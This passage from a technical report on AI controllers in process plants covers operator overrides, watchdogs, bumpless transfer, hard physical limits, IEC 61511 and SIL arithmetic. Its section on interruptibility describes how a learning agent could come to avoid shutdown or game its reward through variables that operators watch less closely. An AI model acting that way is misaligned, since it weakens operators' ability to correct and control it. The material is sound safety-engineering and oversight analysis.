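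Ordinary controllers already have the necessary functions. Rockwell Automation's *Process Proportional + Integral + Derivative (PPID)* documents a PID block that can take commands from several sources, including the operator, the plant's own program and an external system. The operator can lock the block, and a separate input prevents external systems from acquiring it. By default an external system cannot supersede the operator's lock, but a single configuration setting reverses this. The block also has an "override" input for higher-priority program logic, which supersedes the lock by default. The AI should not be connected to that input, because it could then supersede the operator's lock. The AI's account on the control network should also have no right to change these settings.

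A request to stop is still useful once the DCS has control, because it lets the agent close its records and discard its plans. If the agent is given time to finish or undo a step before it loses access, the DCS should time that period itself and cut off access when it ends.

### Heartbeats and watchdogs

If the AI's server crashes, its last value stays in the DCS and the loop looks normal until the temperature drifts. Engineers therefore have the AI send a heartbeat, a signal that keeps changing, such as a counter that increases by one every second. A watchdog timer in the DCS restarts with every change. If the timer reaches its limit, the DCS begins reverting without waiting for a person.

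*Advancing System 800xA* (Gallestey, Lundh and colleagues, 2014) describes a heartbeat between an ABB DCS and an MPC controller on a separate server. An AI vendor can use the same method, but a heartbeat proves only that the program producing it is running. If a separate program on the server advances the heartbeat counter, the counter will continue after the AI's calculation has frozen, so the calculation should advance the counter itself, as its last step. Even then, the heartbeat will continue normally if the AI is running but calculating nonsense.

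The watchdog's time limit is a compromise between responding quickly and avoiding false trips. Suppose the AI sends a heartbeat every second and the network loses one in a thousand. A watchdog that acts on a single missing heartbeat would remove the AI from control about 86 times a day. Requiring three missing heartbeats in a row would reduce this to about once in 30 years if losses were independent, but real network faults come in bursts, so false trips would be more frequent. The three-second wait does not affect a distillation column.

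Many loops have a built-in watchdog. NI's *Fieldbus Parameters (in alphabetical order)* describes two modes for control by an outside computer, which sends setpoints in one and the output itself in the other. If a new value doesn't arrive within the "shed time", the loop drops to another mode, which is called mode shedding. Descriptions differ on what counts as a new value. In *EDC Block Modes (RCAS?)*, a discussion among users of Emerson's DeltaV control system, one contributor writes that the loop sheds if the value has not changed. According to a device manual hosted by ManualsOnline, it sheds if the computer is not writing the value with a good status. Under the first rule, the loop would shed even if a working AI was correctly holding a setpoint at 150 °C all afternoon, while under the second it would not shed if the program froze but kept writing 150 °C. The contributor may just have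 worded it loosely, but an engineer should test which rule applies before relying on the watchdog.

According to the discussion, the DeltaV block for valves that only open or close doesn't allow these remote modes, so it has no built-in shedding. An AI agent that operates such valves as part of a procedure therefore needs a custom watchdog.

On a timeout, the DCS can hold the last output, move to a preset value or change the loop's mode. Rockwell Automation's *PPID shed settings* lists all three, and engineers can combine them. Holding the steam valve at 62% avoids a jump but suits only a short outage. Moving to a preset value causes a sudden disturbance, but it suits a loop where one direction is clearly safer, such as closing the steam or opening the cooling water, or where the last output is suspect. Changing to automatic restores feedback and is usually best if a tuned PID controller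 and a reliable sensor are available.

The manual on ManualsOnline describes a loop that switches to automatic mode if it was receiving setpoints and to manual mode if it was receiving outputs. If the AI moves valves directly, nobody controls the temperature in manual mode until an operator steps in. If the AI sends setpoints, the DCS must also restore a sound target, such as 150 °C in place of 154 °C.

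A plant can also switch away from an AI that is still responding. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight partner agencies, recommends thresholds for defaulting to non-AI systems, for example when the AI's performance drops too low. It also recommends a failsafe that returns every AI-enabled process to traditional automation or manual control, and advises buyers to specify when AI features can be disabled, "with control given to the operator". "Operator" in this guidance mostly means the company that runs the plant, so a contract should state that the person at the screen has this control too.

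### Taking over without a jump

When the fallback controller takes over, its first output should equal the valve's present position. Engineers call this a bumpless transfer. The derivation is short for a PI controller, which is a PID controller without the derivative term:

$$u = K_c\,e + I$$

Here *u* is the valve position, *e* the error (setpoint minus measurement), *K_c* the gain, and *I* the integral term, which includes the starting position and everything the controller has accumulated since. At the moment of transfer, *u* must equal the position the AI has left, *u_AI*. The process determines *e* and the tuning determines *K_c*, so *I* is the only term that can give way:

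$$I_0 = u_{AI} - K_c\,e$$

With the valve at 62%, an error of 2 °C and a gain of 1.5% per °C, *I* must start at 62 − 3 = 59%. The controller's first output is then 3 + 59 = 62%, so the valve does not move.

Suppose nobody presets *I*, and it still holds 41% from the last time the PI controller ran, on a warm night three weeks ago. The first output is 3 + 41 = 44%, so the valve immediately closes by 18 points on a column that is already too cold. The integral term grows at *K_c·e/Tᵢ*, which is 0.3 points a minute when the integral time *Tᵢ* is 10 minutes. At that rate, making up 18 points would take an hour. The rate rises as the column cools and the error grows, but by then the product is out of specification.

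A watchdog can start a reversion at any moment, so the right value of *I* must always be ready. MathWorks, which makes simulation software, describes a tracking mode in which a waiting PID block keeps adjusting its integral term so that its output follows another signal, which here would be the valve position under the AI. Rockwell Automation's *Anti-reset Windup and Bumpless Transfer From Manual To Auto (PID)* describes the same result in a plant controller.

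Another solution is to calculate only the change in valve position and add it to the present position. The teaching text *Integral Windup and Bumpless Transfer* builds such a controller in a few lines of code. It recommends measuring the valve's actual position, because valves stick and people move them by hand. If the AI commanded 62% but the valve stuck at 55%, a fallback that starts from 62% adds its change to the wrong position.

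Some controllers avoid the jump by changing the setpoint to match the current temperature. The error is then zero and *I* becomes 62%. The valve doesn't move, but the column stays at 148 °C until somebody notices that the setpoint has changed.

### Integral windup and the hour after the switch

Integral windup occurs when a controller's integral term keeps accumulating even though its output can't correct the error. The classic cause is a valve that is already fully open. A fallback controller on standby is just as prone to windup, because its output has no effect while the AI controls the valve.

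Suppose the AI runs the column at 148 °C on purpose, because the feed is clean and the product is pure enough at that temperature. A PI controller calculating in the background without tracking has a constant error of 2 °C, which adds 0.3 percentage points a minute to *I*. After two hours *I* has climbed from 59% to 95%, and reverting to the PI controller would make the valve jump from 62% to 98%. Tracking prevents this too, because it ties *I* to the real valve position.

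Tracking is sometimes the wrong remedy. Levine's *Control System Applications* (2018), excerpted by Taylor & Francis, describes a controller that adds reagents to correct the acidity of a liquid pumped in bursts. While the pump is off, the reagent valves lose their air supply and the controller should be in manual. When the pump restarts, the controller should resume with its last automatic output, which is the best guess because the liquid returns at the same rate as before. A controller that had tracked the closed valves would start from zero.

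A bumpless transfer guarantees a smooth first moment and nothing more. If the AI was at fault, 62% may be the wrong position, and the transfer preserves it. Suppose the column needs only 50% to stay at 150 °C. Once it has settled there, the error is zero, so *I* must equal 50%. It started at 59% and has to lose 9 points, which it can do only through negative error:

$$\int e\,dt = \frac{T_i}{K_c}\,(I_{final} - I_0) = \frac{10}{1.5}\,(50 - 59) = -60\ \text{°C·min}$$

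No matter how gentle the handover is, the column has to run too hot by a net 60 degree-minutes, for example 3 °C for 20 minutes. Presetting *I* to 50% would reduce the net excess to zero, but the valve would drop immediately from 62% to 53%. That bump would be an improvement here, but the DCS can't determine in general whether a bump would help. Bumpless transfer is therefore a sensible default, and an operator who knows the usual valve position can then correct it by hand.

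The process also keeps responding to the AI's earlier moves after the switch. The AI may have opened the valve to 62% for two minutes to offset a slug of cold feed, planning to close it again. The PI controller takes over with the valve still open and has no information that the opening was meant to be temporary.

More complex fallback controllers are harder to start. A PI controller needs only one internal value preset, while an MPC controller needs an estimate of the whole column's condition. *Data-driven stabilization of an oscillating flow with LTI controllers* (2024), a study of controllers that suppress oscillations in a fluid, notes that bumpless methods usually need a precise model of the full system. Its method instead sets the new controller's internal state from recent data. A plant that falls back to MPC can do something similar by keeping the MPC running on live measurements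 while the AI is in control. The section on running the plant without the AI covers whether a fallback can cope for hours or days.

### When the AI coordinates twenty loops

When an AI coordinates twenty loops, returning control requires twenty handovers, each with its own integral term and sound setpoint. One permission signal in the DCS, which every loop checks before accepting a value from the AI, is better than twenty separate commands. If each command worked 99.5% of the time, independently of the others, all twenty would work in only about 90% of reversions. Pressing the button withdraws the permission, and so does a broken connection. The display should still list any loop that has failed to switch.

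In a cascade, the inner controller has to be ready first, because a temperature controller can't usefully send setpoints to a flow controller that isn't following them. Setpoints that the AI had moved should return gradually. At 0.2 °C a minute, a return from 154 to 150 °C takes 20 minutes, which gives the neighbouring loops time to adjust. Even so, the loops may disturb one another. The AI might have raised steam and reflux together so that their effects balanced, whereas separate PID controllers each react to the disturbances the others cause. Gentler tuning in the fallback controllers reduces this interaction but makes control slower.

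An operator may want to take back only one loop, such as the reflux. This is easier with MPC than with a trained AI. As Gallestey and colleagues explain, the MPC in ABB's integrated system receives the mode of every PID controller below it and can respond when one stops accepting the MPC's setpoints. It can then solve its optimisation again without that setpoint. A trained policy is a fixed rule that turns measurements into actions, so it has no optimisation to solve again. Unless it was trained with some loops out of its control, it will move the steam as if it still controlled the reflux.

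Twenty loops that can each be under the AI's control or not have about a million combinations, which is too many to test. If engineers divide the loops into five groups and always remove a whole group from the AI's control at once, there are only 32 combinations, and a simulator can test them all. For a small agent like the one at Yokkaichi, whose two valves work as a pair, the safest rule is probably that an operator who takes back either valve takes back both.

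### Letting the AI back in

Removing the AI should be easier than putting it back, so by default it should stay out until a person restores it. The ordinary shed options that NI describes allow an outside computer to return automatically once a fault clears, which is tempting after a brief network fault. Each option also has a "No Return" version that keeps the computer out after the fault has cleared. Rockwell's equivalent is a latch that holds until somebody resets it.

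If the AI regains control automatically, the plant may switch between controllers endlessly. Siemens' *Configuration of Override Control* (2023) describes how this happens in conventional control. ("Override control" has a different meaning here: two controllers share one valve and automatically replace each other.) A flow controller runs a gas pipeline until the pressure nears a limit, and a pressure controller then takes over the valve. Once the pressure falls, the flow controller resumes, the pressure rises again, and the cycle repeats. The same would happen with an AI that pushed a column past a temperature threshold, lost control to a PID controller and resumed as soon as the temperature recovered.

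Conditions for return can also be too strict. *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization* (2026) describes a laboratory pendulum that one learned controller swings up and another balances. Its designers warn that poor switching can wear out the actuator and destabilise the system, but they found the switching region from their theoretical analysis too restrictive. In one run with their final rule, the pendulum swung for 200 seconds without meeting the condition. In a plant, an overly strict condition is less harmful than a loose one, because a working fallback is in control while the AI is on standby.

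Reasonable conditions for returning the column to the AI would be that somebody has explained the fault, the process has stayed within the range of the AI's training for half an hour, and the AI's proposed valve positions have stayed within a few percentage points of the actual ones. The AI also needs a bumpless start. In the remote modes that NI lists, the loop sends its present value to the outside computer as a starting point. But a policy that converts measurements directly into a valve position has no integral term to preset. If its output is 70% when the valve is at 58%, the DCS has to ramp the valve up, which takes 12 minutes at one percentage point a minute.

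The "AI off" button should never select an earlier version of the AI, because that would leave an AI in control. The staff at Yokkaichi told Yokogawa that if a new model didn't work, they could go straight back to the current one. That is a good way to handle a disappointing upgrade, but the older model needs the same checks before it controls the valves.

A button that works with one press will sometimes be pressed by accident. If the fallback is good, an accidental press wastes only a little steam, so a confirmation prompt does more harm in an emergency than it prevents on ordinary days. The prompt should be on the command that restores the AI. It is more important to keep the button well away from the emergency shutdown button and make it look different. An alarm should announce every reversion, whatever caused it, because an operator who wrongly believes the AI is in control may leave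 the column unattended (a later section covers this kind of confusion).

### Can a controller learn from its interruptions?

Every reversion leaves a record, and an AI that keeps learning in service may learn from it. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments, explains that if being switched off ends a learning agent's reward, the agent can earn more by preventing the shutdown. A column controller can't disable a button in the DCS, but it might learn to avoid prompting operators to press it. For example, if its score rewards saving steam and operators revert whenever the temperature passes 152 °C, it might learn to save steam by changing a variable they watch less closely.

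The standard treatment is by Orseau and Armstrong, in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016). In their example, a robot earns 0.6 for sorting boxes in a warehouse and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and a person then has to shut the robot down and carry it in. The robot learns to stay inside, although its designers wanted the outside work more. Orseau and Armstrong's remedy is to treat an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's own behaviour and not as part of its task. In a given situation *s*, the agent chooses action *a* with probability

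$$\theta_t\,b(s)\,\pi_{int}(a|s) + \bigl(1-\theta_t\,b(s)\bigr)\,\pi(a|s)$$

where *π* is its own policy, *π_int* the policy that the interruption imposes, and *b(s)* the probability with which the situation calls for an interruption. The factor *θ_t* is a cap that stays below 1 during learning and approaches 1 over time. The policy *π* is safely interruptible if, for any pattern of interruptions and any imposed policy, some such sequence of caps makes this gap vanish:

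$$\lim_{t\to\infty}\left[V^{*}(h_t) - V^{\pi}(h_t)\right] = 0$$

Here *h_t* is the agent's history up to time *t*, including interruptions. *V\** and *V^π* are the expected future rewards under the best possible policy and the agent's own policy, respectively, both assuming no further interruptions. The definition requires that the agent eventually act as well as it could if nobody were going to interrupt it again. A weaker version requires this only on average over time.

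Whether an algorithm qualifies depends on how it values its actions. Q-learning scores an action by its immediate reward plus the value of the best action available next, while Sarsa uses the value of the action actually taken next. For example, if opening the steam valve earns 1, the best next action is worth 10, and an operator imposes one worth 4 instead, the scores differ. With future value counted at 90%, Q-learning scores the opening at 1 + 9 = 10, the same as without the operator. Sarsa scores it at 1 + 3.6 = 4.6 and becomes less likely to open the valve. Q-learning is called off-policy because it can learn about the best policy while following another one.

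Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible under certain conditions and that Sarsa is not. In their counterexample, an agent can earn 2 on a route where interruptions may occur or 1.8 on a route where they can't. If interruptions succeed at least half the time, the first route is worth less than 1.75, so an agent that counts interruptions when valuing the routes avoids the first one forever. Sarsa can be repaired with a small change so that, after an interruption, it updates its scores with an action drawn from its own policy instead of the imposed one.

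The theorem's conditions are far from those in a process plant. The agent must be able to get from any state to any other, which rules out a reactor whose contents have decomposed. (The section on checking AI commands also covers whether a state is recoverable.) The agent must also try every action in every state infinitely often, and no plant manager would let it try them all even once. The proof also limits the probability that the agent obeys an interruption. One schedule that satisfies the proof is *θ_t* = 1 − 1/log *t*. After a million steps, nearly two years at one a minute, this limit is about 93%, so the agent would carry on in about 7% of the steps where the button calls for an interruption. A plant's button has to work every time from the first day. The DCS can ensure that it does, but the theorem then no longer guarantees what the agent learns.

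Orseau and Armstrong left open whether policy-search methods, which adjust the policy directly, can easily be made safe. The later *AI Safety Gridworlds* classes policy gradient, a common method of this kind, with Sarsa as not safely interruptible without modification. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) considers several agents learning side by side, which would matter for plants like Fadhili if their agents ever learn in service. When an operator interrupts one agent, the plant responds differently to the others, and they learn from that. The paper proposes that independent learners detect interrupted periods and discard the data from them, though Orseau and Armstrong had warned that discarding such data can introduce a bias of its own. Yudkowsky (2017), in *Interruptibility*, treats the problem as part of a larger one called corrigibility,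 which is how to build an advanced agent that lets its makers correct their mistakes in building it. An agent could learn nothing from its interruptions and still not allow those corrections.

For a plant, the most doubtful assumption behind safe interruptibility is that the agent's reward is correct. If it is, the agent loses nothing by ignoring interruptions, because they carry no information about the task. But an operator who takes back control of the column from the AI has often noticed something that the reward omits, such as a pump that has begun to vibrate. A safely interruptible learner would ignore this, while an ordinary learner might draw the wrong conclusion from it. It is better for an engineer to read the operator's reason in the log and change the reward or the limits before the next round of training.

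Most of this difficulty disappears if the controller stops learning before it reaches the plant. Orseau and Armstrong note that one can train an agent to the best policy first and make it interruptible afterwards. A frozen controller, like the simulator-trained model at Yokkaichi, can't learn from an operator pressing the button. It doesn't necessarily need constant replacement, since Tanoguchi told Hydrocarbon Processing that the Yokkaichi model stayed in use after modifications to the plant.

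Reversions can also mislead the next version of the AI if it is built from operating records. Yokogawa built the model that entered service in April 2022 partly from information on how the AI had behaved in operation. If such records include reversions, engineers should mark them and record the valve positions the plant actually received, not the ones the AI sent while it was not in control. Otherwise the new model may learn that a command to open the valve to 80% had no effect, when the command was never applied.

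In *Augmenting PID Control with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Gu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026) remove the AI before operation begins. On a simulated industrial process, they used reinforcement learning to find good fixed values for two settings and left the third to an ordinary PID controller. This combination scored −203, against −205 for the best learned controller and −292 for a PID controller with neutral settings (higher is better). Many of the learned controllers failed outright, depending on the random start of their training. An operator who dislikes the result only has to restore the two settings, but fixed settings can't adjust to changes in the weather or the feed as a live AI can.

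## Physical limits that no software can change

The "AI off" button, the watchdog and the fallback controller are all software in the DCS, so one fault there can disable all three. A plant also needs limits that hold whatever the DCS commands. Some of these limits are much harder to alter than others, and when a vendor says its AI "operates within limits", a buyer can't tell which kind the vendor means.

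### Six places for a limit

Suppose engineers want to keep an AI from overpressurising the distillation column by boiling it too hard. The column normally runs at 4 bar. They could put a limit in any of six places, listed here from the easiest to alter to the hardest:

| Limit | Example on the column | What it takes to alter it |
|---|---|---|
| Number in the AI's configuration | The AI may not ask for more than 70% steam valve opening | An edit on the AI's server, or a new version of the model |
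| Clamp in the DCS | The DCS cuts any command above 70% back to 70% | An engineer's login to the DCS |
| SIS logic | The SIS shuts off the steam at 5 bar | Access to the SIS engineering computer and, on a well-run site, a formal change procedure |
| Hard-wired relay or shutdown button | A pressure switch or a button breaks the circuit that holds the steam shutoff valve open | An electrician at the cabinet |
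| Mechanical stop or restriction orifice | A steel plate with a small hole lets at most 2,600 kg of steam an hour through the line | A fitter, usually with the line out of service |
| Relief valve or bursting disc | The valve opens, or the disc tears, at 6 bar | A workshop that resets the spring, or a different disc |

A limit set in the AI's configuration works only while the AI's program works. If somebody installs a new model with a different settings file, the limit disappears and the DCS doesn't show the change. A penalty in the training score is even weaker, because it only trains the agent to avoid large valve openings.

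The DCS clamp acts on every value it receives, so it keeps working through any failure of the AI's server. But it limits only that value. If an agent substitutes a false temperature reading, the column can run too hot for days while the steam valve sits at 65%, within its allowed range.

The logic in a safety instrumented system (SIS) is software, so it doesn't belong among the limits that software can't change. It runs on a separate computer, the logic solver, which engineers seldom change, but intruders compromised the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia in 2017.

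The relay is the first limit that software cannot change. A spring pushes the steam shutoff valve closed, and the valve stays open only while current flows through a circuit. A relay or button that breaks the circuit closes the valve, and no network message can restore the current while the contact is open.

The restriction orifice in the steam line can keep the column's vapour flow within the relief valve's capacity. If cooling at the top of the column fails, all the vapour that the steam produces has to leave through the relief valve. A kilogram of steam releases about 2,000 kJ, and boiling a kilogram of the column's liquid takes about 350 kJ, a typical figure for a hydrocarbon. Wide open, the steam valve might pass 4,000 kg an hour, enough to boil off about 23 tonnes of liquid. If the relief valve can vent only 18 tonnes an hour, the pressure keeps rising. The orifice limits steam flow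 to 2,600 kg an hour and vapour to about 15 tonnes an hour, which the relief valve can vent whatever the AI, the DCS or the operator does.

This limit holds only if the steam supply pressure doesn't rise, and in many plants software controls that pressure, although it can't resize the hole in the plate. The flow of steam through a small hole rises roughly in proportion to the absolute supply pressure. If that pressure rises by a quarter, the plate passes 3,250 kg of steam an hour, which boils off nearly 19 tonnes an hour, more than the relief valve can vent.

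Limits near the bottom of the table also stay fixed when conditions change. The orifice holds steam to 2,600 kg an hour even on a cold morning when the column needs 2,800. A mechanical stop that keeps a reactor's cooling valve at least 20% open guarantees some cooling, but it also prevents an operator from closing the valve to isolate a leak. Only software can apply limits that vary with the state of the plant, and the next section covers those limits.

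Relief valves and bursting discs need no power or signal, but they can still fail. Some fluids leave solids in the valve's inlet, such as butadiene, the material in the Yokkaichi column, which can form a solid polymer in stagnant pipework. A bursting disc upstream of the valve keeps the fluid away from the valve, but a torn disc doesn't close again, so it vents until somebody isolates the vessel or the pressure is gone.

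A limit described as "hard-coded" may belong in any of the first three rows of the table. A programmer means a value in the source code instead of a settings file, and the next version of the program can change that value. A DCS engineer may mean a clamp that operators can't reach from their screens. A plant manager may think of a physical part. The public account of Yokkaichi mentions "rule-based" limits on the AI but doesn't say which device applies them. A buyer should ask which device holds the limit, who can change it and from where, and how the operators would notice a change.

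### Therac-25

The best-known case of designers moving a limit from hardware into software is the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL). It could treat patients directly with a weak electron beam, or fire a beam roughly a hundred times stronger at a metal target to make X-rays. A turntable moved the right equipment for each mode into the beam. The danger was that the strong beam could fire with no target in its path.

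The Therac-20, an earlier radiation therapy machine, had independent circuits and mechanical interlocks that kept the beam from firing when the turntable was in the wrong position. For the Therac-25, AECL left out most of these protections and relied on software to check the turntable's position. Between 1985 and 1987, the machine gave six patients massive radiation overdoses, and several of them died. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner reconstructed the causes in their 1993 investigation.

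In two of the accidents, the operator had selected X-rays by mistake and corrected the entry within about eight seconds, while the machine was still adjusting its magnets. Part of the software did not register the correction. In another accident, a counter that could hold only 256 values returned to zero at regular intervals, and the software skipped the position check whenever the counter was at zero. Pressing a key at that instant was enough to fire the beam.

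The Therac-20 had the same editing fault that was fatal on the Therac-25. A physicist at the University of Chicago found that the fault had only been blowing fuses on the Therac-20 there, because the hardware stopped the beam each time.

In its safety analysis, AECL had estimated the chance of the computer selecting the wrong energy at 10⁻¹¹, with no apparent justification. The eventual repairs included hardware that could shut off the beam independently of the software.

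A hardware interlock is easier to design for a radiotherapy machine than for most of a chemical plant, because stopping the beam is always safe. Among the equipment an AI controller might run, the closest comparison is the fuel supply of a fired heater. On an exothermic reactor, a crude interlock could itself cause an accident.

### Independence under IEC 61511

IEC 61511, the functional safety standard for process plants, requires separation between the system that controls the process and the one that protects it, though less strictly than engineers sometimes assume. According to the full text, IEC's *Functional safety* (2016), the safety instrumented system (SIS) must be separate and independent from the control system to the extent that its safety integrity isn't compromised, unless the control system itself meets the standard. The two may exchange information and, under certain conditions,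 share devices.

Sensors are the most harmful devices to share. Suppose one temperature sensor serves both the column's PID loop and a high-temperature trip, and it drifts until it reads 10 °C low. The loop adds steam, and the trip doesn't act because it reads the same false value. The standard prohibits sharing a device whose failure could both create a hazard and disable the protection against it, unless an analysis confirms that the overall risk is acceptable. An AI is another reason to be strict, because its developers will want more measurements and the SIS sensors are usually good. Copying their readings to the AI is harmless if data can only flow out of the SIS.

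The standard also lets designers count a protective function in the DCS as reducing a risk by at most a factor of 10. If a control system failure causes the dangerous event, designers can count only one such function, and it must be independent of whatever failed. IEC adds that a backup controller on hot standby doesn't qualify as independent, because it shares parts and firmware with the primary.

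If an AI block runs inside the DCS and shares a processor with the clamp on its output, one fault can both produce a bad command and disable the clamp. The clamp is still worth having, but a risk assessment should probably give it no credit. The case for the factor of 10 is stronger when the AI runs on its own server and the clamp is in the DCS.

These rules apply to control systems in general, and the standard doesn't list what an AI controller may change. Koelemij, a consultant with more than 45 years in process automation, argues in *Why Protecting the AI Is Not the Same as Protecting the Process* (2026) that AI should have no ability to modify shutdown logic, change trip settings, suppress safety functions or bypass safeguards. In practice, that means the AI's network account can't write to the safety instrumented system (SIS) at all, because a rule in the AI's instructions would be the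 weakest kind of limit.

### The button that bypasses the logic solver

Clause 11.2.8 of IEC 61511 covers the shutdown button. It requires manual means, such as an emergency stop push button, to operate the SIS's final elements independently of the logic solver. Final elements are the devices that act on the process, such as the steam shutoff valve. The requirement ends with the words "unless otherwise directed by the SRS", where the SRS is the safety requirements specification that each site writes for its own SIS. So a hard-wired button is the default and a site can depart from it in writing. People who cite the standard as demanding one in every case overstate it. (The consolidated edition, IEC's *Functional safety* (2017), adds an amendment, and a site should take the wording from there.)

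On the column, the shutdown button's contacts sit in the circuit between the logic solver and the shutoff valve. Pressing the button cuts the current and the spring closes the valve, even if the logic solver has frozen with its output on. A shutdown button on a DCS screen, by contrast, needs a working screen, network and logic solver.

A site may have good reason to use the exception when shutdown steps must follow a set order, such as starting emergency coolant before isolating a reactor. A button that releases every valve at once could do damage in that case. The logic solver then has to run the sequence, and the designers have to show some other way that people can still shut down the process if the solver freezes.

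The hard-wired button stops the column but not necessarily the AI, so pressing it, like any other trip, should also withdraw the AI's permission in the DCS.

### How reliable is a limit?

Engineers express the reliability of a SIS separately for each safety function, meaning the whole chain that guards against one hazard. For example, the pressure sensor, the logic and the steam shutoff valve together prevent overpressure. Kenexis, a safety consultancy, complains that people assign reliability targets to parts of a chain, and mocks the practice by imagining a "SIL 3 operator".

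IEC 61511 defines four safety integrity levels (SILs), with two sets of numbers. One set uses the average probability of failure on demand (PFDavg) and applies to functions needed only occasionally. The other counts dangerous failures per hour and applies to functions in constant use. Designers may use either set for functions that act on demand.

| SIL | PFDavg | Risk reduction | Dangerous failures per hour |
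|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The failures that matter most are the hidden ones. A shutoff valve that has rusted open looks exactly like a healthy valve that happens to be open, and stays that way until somebody tests it or the process needs it. Let *λ* be the rate of such dangerous undetected failures and *T* the time between tests. At a time *t* after a successful test, the probability that the function has failed is

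$$1 - e^{-\lambda t} \approx \lambda t$$

as long as *λt* is small. A demand can come at any moment between tests, so the figure that counts is the average:

$$PFD_{avg} \approx \frac{1}{T}\int_0^T \lambda t\,dt = \frac{\lambda T}{2}$$

For the column, take *λ* = 2×10⁻⁶ per hour and a test every year, or 8,760 hours. Then

$$PFD_{avg} \approx \frac{2\times10^{-6} \times 8760}{2} \approx 0.0088$$

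The function would fail about once in 114 demands, which is just within SIL 2. Testing it every two years instead would double the probability of failure on demand to 0.018 and drop the function to SIL 1, with no change to the equipment.

The formula assumes that each test finds every fault, that repairs take no time and that failures occur at random. It therefore leaves out a mistyped trip setting, which fails every time. The IEC acknowledges that engineers can assess many systematic causes of failure only qualitatively. A PFDavg of 0.0088 is best read as the average probability that the hardware fails on demand, assuming the function's design is otherwise correct.

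Kenexis' *Functional Safety Podcast* attributes most failures to sensors and final elements, and criticises an old preoccupation with the logic solver. The column's *λ* could, for example, be split into 0.5×10⁻⁶ for the sensor, 0.1×10⁻⁶ for the logic solver and 1.4×10⁻⁶ for the valve. A logic solver that never failed would then lower the PFDavg only from 0.0088 to 0.0083, so better logic, including AI, can't do much for a trip whose valve sticks.

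A second channel helps far more, if it is really separate. Suppose the column has two complete channels, either of which can shut off the steam. Both have to fail, so the average becomes

$$\frac{1}{T}\int_0^T (\lambda t)^2\,dt = \frac{(\lambda T)^2}{3} \approx 0.0001$$

which is nearly ninety times better. But if one failure in ten has a cause that disables both channels, such as the same deposit plugging both sensors, that cause alone contributes 0.1 × 0.0088, or about 0.0009. The shared cause then makes up about nine tenths of the total. A designer who wants more protection at that point gains almost nothing from more reliable parts, and a good deal from a different type of sensor.

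### If the limit holds, does the AI's quality matter?

People who install AI controllers often argue that, with a good hard limit in place, a bad AI may waste steam and spoil product but can't hurt anybody. They assume that every hazard the AI could cause first drives some measurable quantity past a limit, and that a protective device acts at that limit early enough to bring the process to a safe state. They also assume that the AI can't alter the device, and that the device works as reliably with a bad AI as with a good one.

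This is close to how process safety has always treated operators and PID loops. Koelemij describes the field as starting from the assumption that any actor can eventually be wrong. Similarly, ISO/IEC TR 5469, the international technical report on AI and functional safety, favors a robust architecture that tolerates failures over improving the AI's quality alone, as reproduced in the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Engineers can also test a spring far more convincingly than a neural network. The argument is very nearly right for overpressure from too much steam when the orifice and relief valve are in place.

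Trip protection fails first where nobody foresaw the hazard. Engineers choose trips by working through what could go wrong under the operating practice they know, but an optimiser is designed to change that practice. In the exothermic reactor described earlier, an AI that lets unreacted feed accumulate can make the emergency shutdown inadequate without crossing any limit. Corrosion is another example. If a gas plant removes the same amount of acid gas with 15% less circulating amine, each litre of amine carries about 18% more acid gas, and heavily loaded amine corrodes steel faster. The trips on such a plant measure pressure, level and flow, but not pipe wall thickness.

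Koelemij warns of sequences of actions that are acceptable in isolation but unsafe together, and of small changes that each look plausible while the plant's margin shrinks. For example, closing either of two valves on a pipe full of cold liquid is harmless, but closing both traps the liquid, which can expand and burst the pipe if the sun warms it. IEC 61511 tells designers to look for such combinations across the whole site, such as several units relieving to the flare at once. Suppose five columns like the one above share a flare that can burn 50 tonnes an hour. If three of them relieve at 15 tonnes an hour each, the flare can handle the total of 45, but all five would send 75. The designers may have assumed that a brief loss of cooling would never lift more than three relief valves. That may have been true when operators ran each column at a different distance from its limit, but it is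 no longer true once an AI runs all five equally close to the limit, even if no single column exceeds any of its limits.

As explained above, the AI may be able to affect the device if the two share sensors. Even with separate sensors, the AI can affect how often the device has to operate.

A demand is an occasion on which the process needs the protective function. When demands are rare, the frequency of the hazardous event is roughly

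$$f = D \times PFD_{avg}$$

where *D* is the number of demands a year. With a demand every ten years, *D* is 0.1, and the column's SIS fails when needed 0.1 × 0.0088 = 0.00088 times a year, or about once in 1,140 years. Now suppose that upsets that raise the pressure by a full bar occur once in ten years, and upsets of at least half a bar once in two years. An AI finds that it can push more feed through the column at 4.5 bar than at 4. The trip is still at 5 bar, so an upset of half a bar is now enough to reach it. *D* rises to 0.5 and the hazardous event to 0.0044 a year, about once in 230 years. The risk has gone up about fivefold, although the AI has never exceeded a limit and the SIS is exactly as good as before.

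Testing five times as often, roughly every ten weeks, would restore the original figure. But testing a shutoff valve usually means interrupting the steam, so few sites would want to do it, and keeping the AI at 4 bar is cheaper.

If demands become much more frequent, the multiplication no longer works. With a demand every week, the hazardous event follows within days of any hidden failure, so its frequency approaches *λ*, which is 2×10⁻⁶ an hour, or about once in 57 years. That rate falls in the SIL 1 band. An AI that repeatedly relies on a SIL 2 trip is in effect using it as a controller, which reduces it to SIL 1.

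The effect can also go the other way. An AI that holds the pressure steadier than an operator would may trip the column less often, even if the average pressure is slightly higher. Only measurement can show which happens at a given plant, and counting trips is a weak test. At 0.5 demands a year, there is a 61% chance of a year without a trip. Even four years without one, about as long as the Yokkaichi AI has been in service, would happen 14% of the time at that rate and only 67% of the time at the lower rate. Counting near misses, such as every time the pressure passes 4.7 bar, and comparing the count with the years before the AI would be a much better test.

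The safety requirements specification must already state the assumed demand rate for each function. If the AI changes how close the plant runs to its trips, the site should revise that rate and recalculate whatever depends on it before the AI takes control.

### AI inside the safety function

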